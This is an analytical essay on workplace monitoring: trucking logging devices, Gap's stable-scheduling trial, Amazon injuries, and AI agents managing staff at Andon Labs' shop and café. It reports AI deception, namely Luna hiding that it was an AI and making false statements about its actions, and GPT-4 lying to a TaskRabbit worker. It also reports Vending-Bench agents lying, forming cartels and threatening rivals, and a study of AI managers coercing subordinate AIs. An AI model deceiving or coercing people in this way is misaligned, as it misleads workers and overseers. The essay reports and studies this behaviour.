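The US electronic logging rule gives better evidence of cause and effect, because it imposed monitoring on some firms and changed almost nothing for others. From 18 December 2017, the Department of Transportation required nearly all heavy trucks to carry a device that records the driver's working hours, replacing a paper log that was much easier to falsify. In 2015 the department estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

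*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small firms with large ones before and after the rule. The data covered four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to the start of September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The control group was eight large carriers that had fitted the devices years earlier. Both groups faced the same economy and winter, so a change that appeared only among the small firms was probably due to the rule.

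The device reduced breaches of the hours rules, as its makers had promised. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) gives some of the team's underlying figures. Inspectors found an intentional breach in 10.6 per cent of their inspections of independent owner-operators before the device was required, and in 6.0 per cent once enforcement became strict.

Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose instead. Officers recorded an average of 248 a week by owner-operators in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, a rise of about 43 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for the large carriers. The University of Arkansas reports a lower estimate from the later study, 26 per cent for one-truck firms. The weekly number of crashes rose by 11.6 per cent for owner-operators and fell very slightly for large carriers.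 After adjusting for factors such as freight volume and the number of registered firms, the team concluded only that small firms' crashes had not fallen relative to those of large firms and might have increased.

Most of these drivers are paid by output. A driver who used to drive for twelve hours at 55 miles an hour covered 660 miles. If the device now makes that driver stop after eleven hours, covering the same distance means averaging 60. The device records the hours but not the tailgating. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people who can no longer commit one offence without being caught turn to another. Here the second offence may be more dangerous, because fatal truck crashes are linked much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

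The study has limits. Police officers and inspectors see only a small part of what happens on the road, so a count of violations depends partly on where they look. Small firms differ from large ones in many ways, and the data end less than nine months after the rule began. When Scott and colleagues published their early figures, they urged caution and invited others to repeat the work. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the department's forecast, at least for those first months.

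The device also did not end cheating on hours. After a crash in Virginia killed three people in December 2022, federal investigators found that the truck driver's fatigue was the probable cause and that fake electronic logs had contributed, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA told to strengthen ELD requirements*. They asked for stricter requirements to stop companies and drivers from creating false records. Karen Levy argues in *Labor Under Many Eyes* that the device also gave employers and other companies a foundation for additional surveillance of their own. In effect, a safety regulator had already faced the political opposition to putting a monitor in every cab.

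### What a cheap rota costs the shop

Retailers that change people's shifts from week to week assume that this saves money. The clothing chain Gap let researchers test this in a randomised trial from November 2015 to August 2016, reported in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert et al., 2018). The researchers assigned 19 stores around San Francisco and Chicago to a programme of steadier schedules and 9 to a control group. All 28 stores had already begun to publish schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped putting staff on call for shifts that might never happen, so the trial tested what further stability would add.

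Managers in the 19 stores tried to keep shift start and end times the same across the week and to give each person the same shifts every week. They offered a core group a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager, and some stores received extra staff when the researchers expected this to raise sales.

Williams and colleagues first reported that median sales rose by 7 per cent and sales per hour of labour by 5 per cent. The later journal analysis found a smaller rise in sales. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* gives a 5.1 per cent rise in productivity, from 3.3 per cent more sales and 1.8 per cent less labour. These figures are the safest to use because they compare all the stores in the programme with all the others, whether or not the managers did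 as the researchers asked. Even 3.3 per cent is a good result in an industry where companies often work hard for gains of 1 or 2 per cent.

The staff gained some control over their time but no extra pay. In the 19 stores, 75 per cent of those who answered a survey said they had a say in which days they worked, against 66 per cent in the control stores, and more of them thought that managers assigned hours fairly. In the quarter when the programme was at its peak, they worked about an hour and a half less per week than staff in the control stores. Equitable Growth attributes the saving in labour to punctuality and effort, not to cuts in scheduled hours. This is hard to reconcile with the first report, in which scheduled hours were also lower, by about an hour a week, when the programme was running. The trial was good for the company and improved the staff's schedules, but about half of the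 part-time staff in both groups wanted more hours, and the trial does little for anyone who can't live on 18 hours a week.

Williams and colleagues say the software did not find the better schedules by itself because its objective counted every hour of wages but left out the customers who leave when nobody can find the right size, the cost of training replacements, and the hours managers spend fixing the schedule. With stable schedules, a manager of one medium-sized store needed an hour and a half to write a schedule instead of three or four hours. Sta­bility also kept more of the experienced staff, though total turnover did not change.

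Head office caused much of the instability. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on late changes to deliveries and promotions, and on visits from executives. One manager had to add 100 to 150 hours of work at four days' notice to prepare for such a visit. Head office staff still tended to trust the software's schedules over the managers, and attributed complaints to "emotional scheduling".

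The result comes from 28 stores of one chain, and because the practices were introduced together, nobody can tell which of them produced the sales. But it does show that a schedule can look cheap only because the software leaves out some of its costs. The shift-swapping app also gave workers more freedom. In the stores that had it, 62 per cent of part-time hourly staff used it to post or pick up a shift, and nearly a quarter of the completed swaps took less than five minutes.

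### Injuries at Amazon

In December 2024 the Democratic-led staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, under Bernie Sanders, accused Amazon of putting speed before safety. RetailWire's *Senate Investigation Alleges Amazon Ignored Alarming Injury Warnings* (2024) gives the main comparisons from their report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). Amazon's warehouses recorded 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and its workers were "twice as likely" to get hurt as other warehouse workers. Both figures can be right because the industry average includes Amazon. If Amazon employed half of all warehouse workers and they were hurt at twice the rate of the other half, Amazon's injury rate would be a third above the average.

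We can't tell from comparisons like this how much of the difference is due to software. Warehouses vary in their goods, their robots and the experience of their staff, and a company that records minor injuries thoroughly looks worse than one that doesn't. The committee's stronger evidence came from inside Amazon.

During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed their speed requirements. An internal study called Project Soteria found that each policy had lowered the risk of injury, and the team behind it asked for both to become permanent. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that company leaders refused because of a possible "negative" effect on productivity, according to documents cited by a Senate committee.

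A second internal study, Project Elderwand, covered workers who take goods off the shelves. Its researchers estimated in 2021 that the risk of lower-back injury increased after 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or one every 18 or 19 seconds without a break. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* reports that the committee found Amazon never enforced this as a limit because of the possible effect on "customer experience". Workers told the committee that they regularly exceeded it.

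Amazon called the main premise of the report "fundamentally flawed" and accused the committee of twisting information to fit a false narrative. According to Common Dreams, it also described the Soteria paper as "analytically unsound" and defended comparing its injury rates with those of similar employers. A second team in the company had audited Soteria and suggested that the injuries were due to workers' "frailty". According to Carrier Management (2024), Amazon said a pilot had shown the Elderwand team's proposed remedy to be "ineffective".

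Amazon has a point about Soteria. The workers who escaped discipline were not chosen at random, and the pandemic changed much else in the warehouses, including the volume of orders and who came to work. The study is therefore only suggestive evidence that pressure to meet a rate injures people. But frailty is a weak alternative explanation. It might explain why some workers get hurt more than others, but it would explain a fall in injuries only if the workforce had become less frail at the same time. Amazon's answer on Elderwand is better, since a remedy can fail even where the danger is real, but it leaves open what the company did next about the movements.

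The argument continues in New York, where Amazon workers have obtained a state investigation into their warehouse, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* records a third consecutive annual fall in injuries across American private industry, so Amazon's progress would be exceptional only if its injury rate fell faster than that.

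### The software or the target?

Employers choose the targets, so a vendor can fairly object that its software only applies them. Testing this would require changing the target and the software one at a time.

Amazon and Gap both came close to the first test. Amazon stopped punishing people for a low work rate, and its own researchers concluded that fewer got hurt. Gap kept its scheduling program but asked managers to put regular hours ahead of some of its recommendations, and sales went up. Injuries from an excessive pace and family lives upset by erratic shifts therefore seem to result mainly from the targets the companies set. Better software with the same targets might make these harms worse, since it would detect more of the short pauses in which warehouse pickers used to rest.

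The trucking rule was close to the second test, and it makes the vendor's defence look too simple. Drivers already had a legal limit on their hours and were already paid by output. The device changed only how the limit was enforced, and unsafe driving rose. Paying drivers by the hour might have prevented this, but as long as their pay stayed the same, precise enforcement of the hours limit gave them a reason to break other rules.

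The cause of stress is harder to identify. Ravid and colleagues found stress even where the monitoring had no stated purpose, which suggests that constant observation is stressful in itself. Siegel and colleagues found that monitored workers were less satisfied when they also had performance targets, but could not establish that the targets added to stress. On this evidence, an employer who relaxes the targets but keeps the monitoring can expect to remove only part of the strain.

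Software also removes leeway that people had used to make bad targets bearable. Kumar and Narayanan describe Indian warehouses where handheld devices and better layouts raised output, but where rigid targets took no account of floods or heat. A supervisor standing in the same water might have waived the target for the day. Truckers had made a similar allowance for themselves. A driver from a small firm often has to wait while a customer loads the truck, and the waiting uses up legal working hours. With a paper log, the driver could hide the lost time by writing down a false entry. That was illegal and sometimes dangerous, but it made up for a delay that the customer had caused. Scott and his colleagues suggested more flexible hours rules for drivers in this position, which the electronic logging device would then enforce.

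## What happens when an AI agent is the boss?

The scanners, rotas and apps described so far apply rules or objectives that people wrote. Somebody at Amazon chose 1.25 seconds as the shortest acceptable gap between two scans, and the software only compares each gap with that number. An AI manager is a general-purpose AI agent with a business goal and authority over human staff. Its owner tells it to make a profit, and the agent itself decides whether the business needs a rule about lateness, what the rule should be, and what to do about someone who breaks it.

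An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. A program gives the model its instructions, the latest messages and a list of tools, such as email, a telephone line and a payment card. The model writes its next step, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. That text has a limited length, so the agent keeps older material in files and has to search them to use it. The agent can read a message about a sick child and rearrange the week's schedule, which a scanner cannot do. But it may not have written its rules yet, so nobody can look them up in advance.

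Most of what is publicly known about AI managers in real workplaces comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that looks for failures in AI agents by letting them run small businesses. One agent, Luna, manages a shop in San Francisco, and another, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in each business acts as chief executive, and sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

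### A shop with one instruction

Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put Luna, an AI agent, in charge of it, with $100,000 to spend, a company card and internet access. Luna's only instruction was to start a business there and run it profitably. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras, and customers who want to buy something talk to it on a wired blue telephone.

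Luna advertised the shop's jobs on the website Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes, and turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. Nobody had told Luna to conceal this, but it said that putting it in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

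Luna's response to an employee's phone use is the clearest example of an AI manager inventing a rule for people. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna looked through camera footage, found an employee checking a phone during a slow hour, and updated the employee handbook. A human manager might have done the same, or might have excused the phone use because the shop was empty. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, lists the surveillance alongside false statements Luna made about its own actions.

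Success also reports that Luna paid women two dollars an hour less than the man it had hired. This claim needs more support than one magazine article. Luna had only three employees before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires, whose reporters visited the shop, and a pay gap among three people can't show bias. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), an apparently AI-written commentary on Andon Labs' findings, says that the lab's agents paid above the market rate and raised their offers when applicants asked. If so, a pay gap could arise simply because some applicants asked for more and others didn't.

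It is also unclear which model made these decisions. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, names Claude Opus 4.8. TechFeed also gives the wrong year for the shop's opening. That is a reason to prefer The Next Web's account, but the lab could have changed models between April and August. According to the OECD entry, Luna also used Google models.

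Luna was an erratic shopkeeper. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It chose a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask somebody to come in. John Torous and Jill Noorily, two members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. By mid-August, LobsterBlog reports, $61,186 of the money was left. Some of the rest presumably paid for stock and fittings that the shop still had, so not all of it was lost. The shop had not made a profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one.

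### Every request for leave approved

Mona's problems in Stockholm began with the groceries. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, relays Andon Labs' account that in the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest deliveries on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

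Mona and Luna were lenient with their staff. According to TechFeed, the two approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. LobsterBlog adds that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the business closed. One agent offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account.

Some of this generosity was bad for the people who received it. An employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, and Luna agreed. California restricts seven-day weeks and can require extra pay for the seventh day, so the schedule may have broken the law, and Andon Labs would have been liable. A decent human manager would have checked the law and perhaps asked how much the car cost. Luna later wrote, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." That describes a proxy going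 wrong, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about what caused it. The simpler explanation is that an employee asked for something and the model said yes, as assistants like Claude usually do.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Six days before hiring anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and more after that would bring dismissal. According to TechFeed, one employee was later late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

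Luna had written a rule about lateness but did not look it up, so the rule had no effect on how it answered the next apology. If the late arrivals were spread evenly, the third one came by about the fifth shift. A time clock with a counter would have applied the rule more reliably, and Amazon's system for warning slow pickers does not have this problem.

Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal. Luna found the rule but at first proposed only a warning, which TechFeed calls verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls formal. A researcher then pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna went through the full record and recommended dismissal, offering a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People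 at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, but the lab's earlier count recorded 27 late arrivals in the two businesses and no warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were about the employee's other conduct or came after the count ended.

In mid-August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the story in TIME as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. LobsterBlog draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a human manager had made the desired outcome clear and Claude complied. Andon Labs wrote that Luna "needed a nudge". Language models tend to go along with whoever is prompting them, and here the prompts came from people who were already asking about grounds for dismissal. But what they told Luna was true, and under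 Luna's own handbook the employee should have been fired long before. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

Luna does make smaller decisions alone. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, it claims to make dozens a day, mostly without human input. It says these include staff schedules, which may matter to employees as much as the handbook does.

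### The same case, seven models

Andon Labs then replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of them recommended firing the employee every time, and that the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was an exception and never recommended it, which the lab did not explain. Someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model often criticised as too eager to agree with its users, would not fire anyone. The lab then tested that model too, and it chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

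With only three runs, a model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of recommending it every time, and the same chance of never recommending it. If all seven models had even odds, it would be unlikely for four of them to recommend dismissal in every run, so most of them probably did lean towards it. How the models rank against each other is much less certain.

The ranking also doesn't measure ruthlessness. The handbook prescribed dismissal and the record supported it, so a model that read both carefully would choose dismissal whatever its attitude to staff. To separate competence from ruthlessness, the lab would need a case in which firing someone is profitable but unfair, such as a reliable employee who has slowed down after an injury at work.

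LobsterBlog reports a more direct measure, from scenarios in which employees' interests conflict with those of the business. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, sided with employees 63 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 per cent of the time. It is hard to say which is the better boss without seeing the scenarios, because siding with an employee who wants to be paid for overtime is quite different from siding with one who wants the shop closed on a Saturday.

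The models were even more lenient when hiring. There were several reasons for concern about the applicant to replace the dismissed employee, including frequent job changes. The models took those changes as a sign of broad experience, and all 21 replays recommended hiring. When Andon Labs reminded the models what had gone wrong with the last employee, 18 of the 21 runs proposed checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway. It then recommended hiring again, as did 17 of 21 replays. The lab then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant didn't get the job.

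### Interviews by AI on a larger scale

Luna's few phone calls provide little evidence about whether AI can interview people well, but a much larger experiment provides more. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standard test.

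Interviews by AI led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more people still in the job after 30 days. Because the last two increases were almost equal, the additional recruits seem to have been about as likely to stay as the others. In the transcripts, the AI's interviews drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision, which may explain the results.

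Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by an AI. Of those given a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI, and only about 5 per cent of those interviewed by it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. This weakens Luna's excuse for keeping quiet, at least for entry-level jobs like these. Applicants to a small shop may object more, since the AI on the phone will also be their boss.

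The experiment tested AI on one task in a hiring process that people controlled. The AI asked the interview questions, and a recruiter who could compare many candidates judged the answers. Luna both asked the questions and judged the answers, and treated a patchy work history as a strength. The experiment's good results therefore support using AI to interview candidates, but they are little evidence that AI would do well as an employer.

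### Hiring a person for an errand

An AI agent can direct people without running a shop. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to help it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. As in Luna's recruitment, honesty might have got in the way of the task, but GPT-4 went further and lied in reply to a direct question.

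RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical errands. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and agents can search the listings and make bookings. Early demand was low. Reece Rogers of *Wired* offered his services there and earned nothing, and some of the work on offer was publicity for AI start-ups. It is often hard to tell whether an agent ordered an errand on its own initiative or because a person told it to.

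If this kind of work grows, Luna's leniency may be a poor guide to how agents will treat the people who do it. Luna dealt with the same few people for months, and every concession went to someone who had asked for it. An agent that books a stranger for twenty minutes never has to forgive lateness or refuse leave, because it can book someone else next time.

### Is the softness likely to last?

The experiments count against a popular picture of the AI boss as one that squeezes its staff. Luna and Mona had one instruction, to make a profit, but they overpaid their staff and were forgiving and forgetful. Most employees faced nothing worse than confusion. Petersson told reporters that the dismissal did not show that an AI boss is more ruthless than a human one.

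Forgetfulness and softness are separate traits, however, and one may outlast the other. Forgetfulness is a technical weakness that developers have good reason to fix. Andon Labs' earlier work with Anthropic suggests how this might go. In the first phase, their shopkeeping agent Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The Next Web reports that most of the loss-making weeks disappeared with a newer model and better tools, though the agent remained naive about contracts and impostors. An agent that remembers its handbook will probably apply it, as the replays also suggest.

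Softness depends more on what developers train a model to prefer, and they can change that. *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, a set of research slides, describes an experiment in which an AI agent chose between options that were better or worse for employees, shareholders, consumers and society. From its choices the researchers estimated a utility function of a standard form,

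U = (Σ aᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where xᵢ is what group i receives, aᵢ is the weight the agent gives that group, and ρ sets how readily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. By default, the agent put employees and shareholders ahead of consumers and society. Describing the organisation's identity and goals to the agent moved its choices only part of the way towards those goals. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, produced steadier choices that carried over to new situations.

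Suppose ρ = 1, the simplest case, and an AI manager must choose between a rota worth 10 to employees and one worth 14 to shareholders. With weights of 0.6 for employees and 0.4 for shareholders, the first rota scores 6 and the second 5.6, so the agent chooses the first. If retraining reverses the weights but leaves the agent's skill and memory unchanged, the scores become 4 and 8.4, and it chooses the second.

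Other tests of recent models have produced harsh behaviour. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models compete to earn money from vending machines. Gizmodo reports that the best earner, Claude Opus 5, lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Its victims were simulated, and none was an employee. But the same developer made Luna's model, which suggests that an agent that is gentle with staff may not be gentle with everyone who gets in the way of its goal.

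Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, put a model in charge of another AI that refuses to complete a task. They recorded how far the manager went to pressure it and whether the manager lied about the result. Nobody prompted the manager to escalate. Anthropic's models neither made threats nor falsely claimed success, which set them clearly apart from every other developer's models. The choice of supplier may therefore matter a good deal to anyone who works under an AI agent. However, the subordinate in the study was an AI. A model might treat a person better, and a person could also quit.

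Petersson is uneasy about where training is heading. LobsterBlog quotes him as saying that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless" and to follow goals, and that humans may not want a future in which such models can fire people.

His own shop can't show how such a model would treat ordinary employees. Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works there, guarantees their pay and says it will overrule an illegal or unethical decision, so Luna could not have cut anyone's wages to save the business. The staff also knew they were in an experiment and that the lab was ultimately in charge, which may have made punctuality seem optional. And because the lab never expected a profit, no owner was demanding one from Luna every month, as an ordinary employer would. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it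 was opening up its platform. This could put similar agents to work for owners who offer their staff none of these protections.

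## Why would automation spread from tasks to directing people?

An owner who can put an AI agent in charge of staff may not want to. People who expect AI to direct a large share of human work give four reasons why owners will come round to it:

1. AI will master thinking work before physical work, so for a time AI will supply the plans and people the hands.
2. AI makes it cheap to monitor and instruct people, so firms will supervise work they used to leave to trust.
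3. Firms that hold back will lose business to firms that don't.
4. AI agents have goals in the physical world but no bodies, so they will hire people who do.

These reasons are largely independent. Cheap monitoring would be enough to change a warehouse or a cleaning company, but AI would direct most physical work in the economy only if thinking were also automated well before lifting and carrying.

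### The plans and the hands

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, they expect physical work to be automated later than office work because it is more varied and data about it is expensive to gather. Office workers leave documents and meeting notes that an AI can learn from, while bricklayers mostly don't. Robots are also slow to produce. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years even if the design were perfect.

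Davidson and Hadshar call the period in between "AI-directed human labour". A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow every action and give specific advice in real time. The AI could use the same data to run whole factories better and to coordinate many people on a complicated project, changing the plan as they work. This is like the headset in *Manna*, but with a far more capable program. Davidson and Hadshar say only that it will be possible, and concede that people might lose some of their freedom in exchange for the extra output.

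There is some evidence that AI is already replacing thinking work. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million American workers to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't. Within six quarters, junior employment at the adopters had fallen by about 9 per cent relative to the other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. The effect is still too small or too local to show in broader figures. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no fall in total job postings in the firms and industries that use AI most, though they did not look at particular occupations.

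### A tenfold rise, or a threefold one?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers by 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for more people in manual work, then round the result down from 12.

The factor for workers comes from studies of how much output varies within a firm. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation was 20 per cent of average output, and in a similar study about 30 per cent. A worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 740, therefore produces 1.6 or 1.9 times the average. A factor of 2 would mean that AI lifts the average worker slightly beyond that level. Better instructions can improve technique and cut out waiting, but they can't supply the strength and stamina that most of Taylor's iron handlers lacked.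 Even a factor of 1.5 is generous, because with a standard deviation of 30 per cent it would make the average worker as productive as the best in twenty.

The factor for organisations has a larger problem, because firms differ in their machines and the skill of their staff as well as in their planning. In the papers Davidson and Hadshar cite, a firm two standard deviations above average is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Suppose one bakery produces three times as much per worker as another. If its newer oven and more experienced bakers account for a factor of 2, its planning accounts for only 1.5, and the other bakery could gain no more than that from an AI that sent it better plans. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by using two standard deviations here instead of three, because AI can't quickly improve physical equipment. The bakers' skill may also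 count twice, in this factor and in the factor for workers.

They cite no study for the doubling of the manual workforce. If 40 people in every 100 now do physical work, doubling that number would require 40 of the other 60 to join them and find tools and machines to work with. So far there is only a hint of this shift. Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) finds that 38.5 per cent of Americans who switch jobs now also change their type of work, up from 35 per cent in 2019. Data centre technician jobs are among the fastest-growing destinations, but so are jobs in AI.

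The estimate is sensitive to modest changes in each factor. The cautious figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.5 |
| More people in manual work | 2 | 1.2 |
| Combined | 12, rounded to 10 | 2.7 |

A nearly threefold gain would still be extraordinary. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year takes 50 years to grow that much, and most employers would be delighted with a gain of 10 per cent. A smaller estimate therefore weakens the forecast of an industrial explosion much more than it weakens employers' motive to direct people with AI.

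The more serious doubt is whether the gain exists at all. Davidson and Hadshar infer it from differences between workers and between firms, not from any trial of AI instructions. The meta-analyses of electronic monitoring found almost no overall effect on performance. An AI that explains how to do the job better might improve performance even though monitoring alone does little, but that still needs evidence.

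### When watching becomes cheap

Employers trust many people to work unsupervised because supervising them would cost more than it saves. Suppose a company sends cleaners into empty offices at night, and each skips tasks worth £1 an hour to the company. A supervisor who costs £20 an hour and oversees ten cleaners adds £2 to the cost of each cleaner's hour, so the company doesn't hire one. If an AI can check photographs of every room for 20p per cleaner per hour, the company can gain up to 80p for each hour a cleaner works. The same reasoning applies to home carers, gardeners and anyone else who works alone because nobody could afford to send a second person.

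Cheap monitoring can also lower pay. In 1984 the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued that employers who can't watch their workers pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose. In a simplified version, let e be the value to the worker of the effort saved by slacking, q the chance of being caught and dismissed, and V the amount by which this job beats the worker's next-best option. Slacking doesn't pay if

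qV ≥ e, or V ≥ e/q.

If slacking saves a worker effort worth £5 and carries a 5 per cent chance of being caught and fired, the job must be worth at least £100 more than the alternative to deter the worker from slacking. If AI raises the chance to 50 per cent, £10 is enough. The company can then cut pay for everyone, including workers who never slacked.

This assumes that monitoring recovers the skipped work. If the AI recovers only a tenth of it, the company spends 20p to save 10p. Workers can also leave. The company's gain of 80p an hour comes to £1,400 per cleaner over a year of 1,750 hours. If replacing a cleaner costs £3,000, the company loses money only when monitoring drives out at least 47 more cleaners in every 100 each year. That could happen where other employers are hiring and don't use the software. Where neither is true, quitting is a weak defence, and cleaners would have to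 bargain together for a share of the saving or a say in how the company uses the photographs. They could also resist without leaving, as truckers did under the electronic logbook.

### Can a reluctant firm hold out?

An owner who dislikes using AI to direct workers may still adopt it to compete. Suppose two delivery firms charge £100 for the same job and each spends £95, of which £50 is wages. One of them uses AI to direct its workers and cuts its wage cost by a tenth. It can now charge £95 and make the same £5 profit, while its rival makes nothing at that price. Unless the rival's owner copies the software or finds another saving, the firm will gradually go out of business.

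EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports a warning that competition could weaken workers' bargaining power. It also cites an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles, so handing tasks to AI can lead to people giving direction as well as receiving it.

A practice must save money before competition forces firms to adopt it, and firms don't always know which practices do. Gap's head office trusted its scheduling program even though steadier hours would have increased sales, so a rival that copied its schedules would have copied a mistake. Firms also compete for staff, and one that manages people less closely may find it easier to recruit.

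This argument is also in tension with the tenfold estimate. Davidson and Hadshar's biggest factor comes from large differences in how well firms are run, but if competition quickly forced firms to copy better management, those differences would already have disappeared. Their best reply is that software spreads more easily than know-how, because a vendor can sell the same program to every delivery firm in the country, while a good depot manager can work in only one depot. This is plausible, though many firms would first need to replace their computer systems. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, reports that most organisations are at an early stage with AI and many lack the systems to automate coordination on a large scale.

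### Are companies already replacing managers?

If AI were taking over the job of directing people, managers should be getting scarcer, and business leaders talk as if they are. Goldman reports that in a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 41 per cent said their companies had trimmed layers of management in the past year. The internet company Cloudflare cut about a fifth of its workforce while posting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that most of those who left were "measurers", by which he meant middle managers and people in finance, law and auditing. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a new AI engineering division at Meta with 50 employees for every manager.

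Counts of actual teams are less dramatic. Harter's *Span of Control* cites figures from the polling company Gallup showing that the average American manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. Gallup puts the rise since 2013 at nearly 50 per cent, although Lichtenberg writes that the average has nearly doubled. The median has stayed at five or six, so a minority of very large teams must be pulling up the average. For example, if nine managers have six direct reports each and a tenth has 55, the average is 10.9. If the tenth manager takes on another 12 people, the average rises to 12.1 without any change to the other nine teams.

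Payroll records give conflicting evidence on whether managers now oversee more people. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) cites the payroll firm Gusto, which found nearly six workers per manager at 8,500 small businesses, up from a little over three in 2019. Hanowell's *Are teams getting bigger?* used records from ADP, another payroll firm, for companies with at least 250 employees and found no clear growth in team size up to May 2025. Teams in the technology industry, where executives talk most about cutting managers, had shrunk from 6.6 people in 2019 to 5.3. Hanowell suggests that executives find these cuts harder than they expect, partly because the middle managers at risk often make the decisions.

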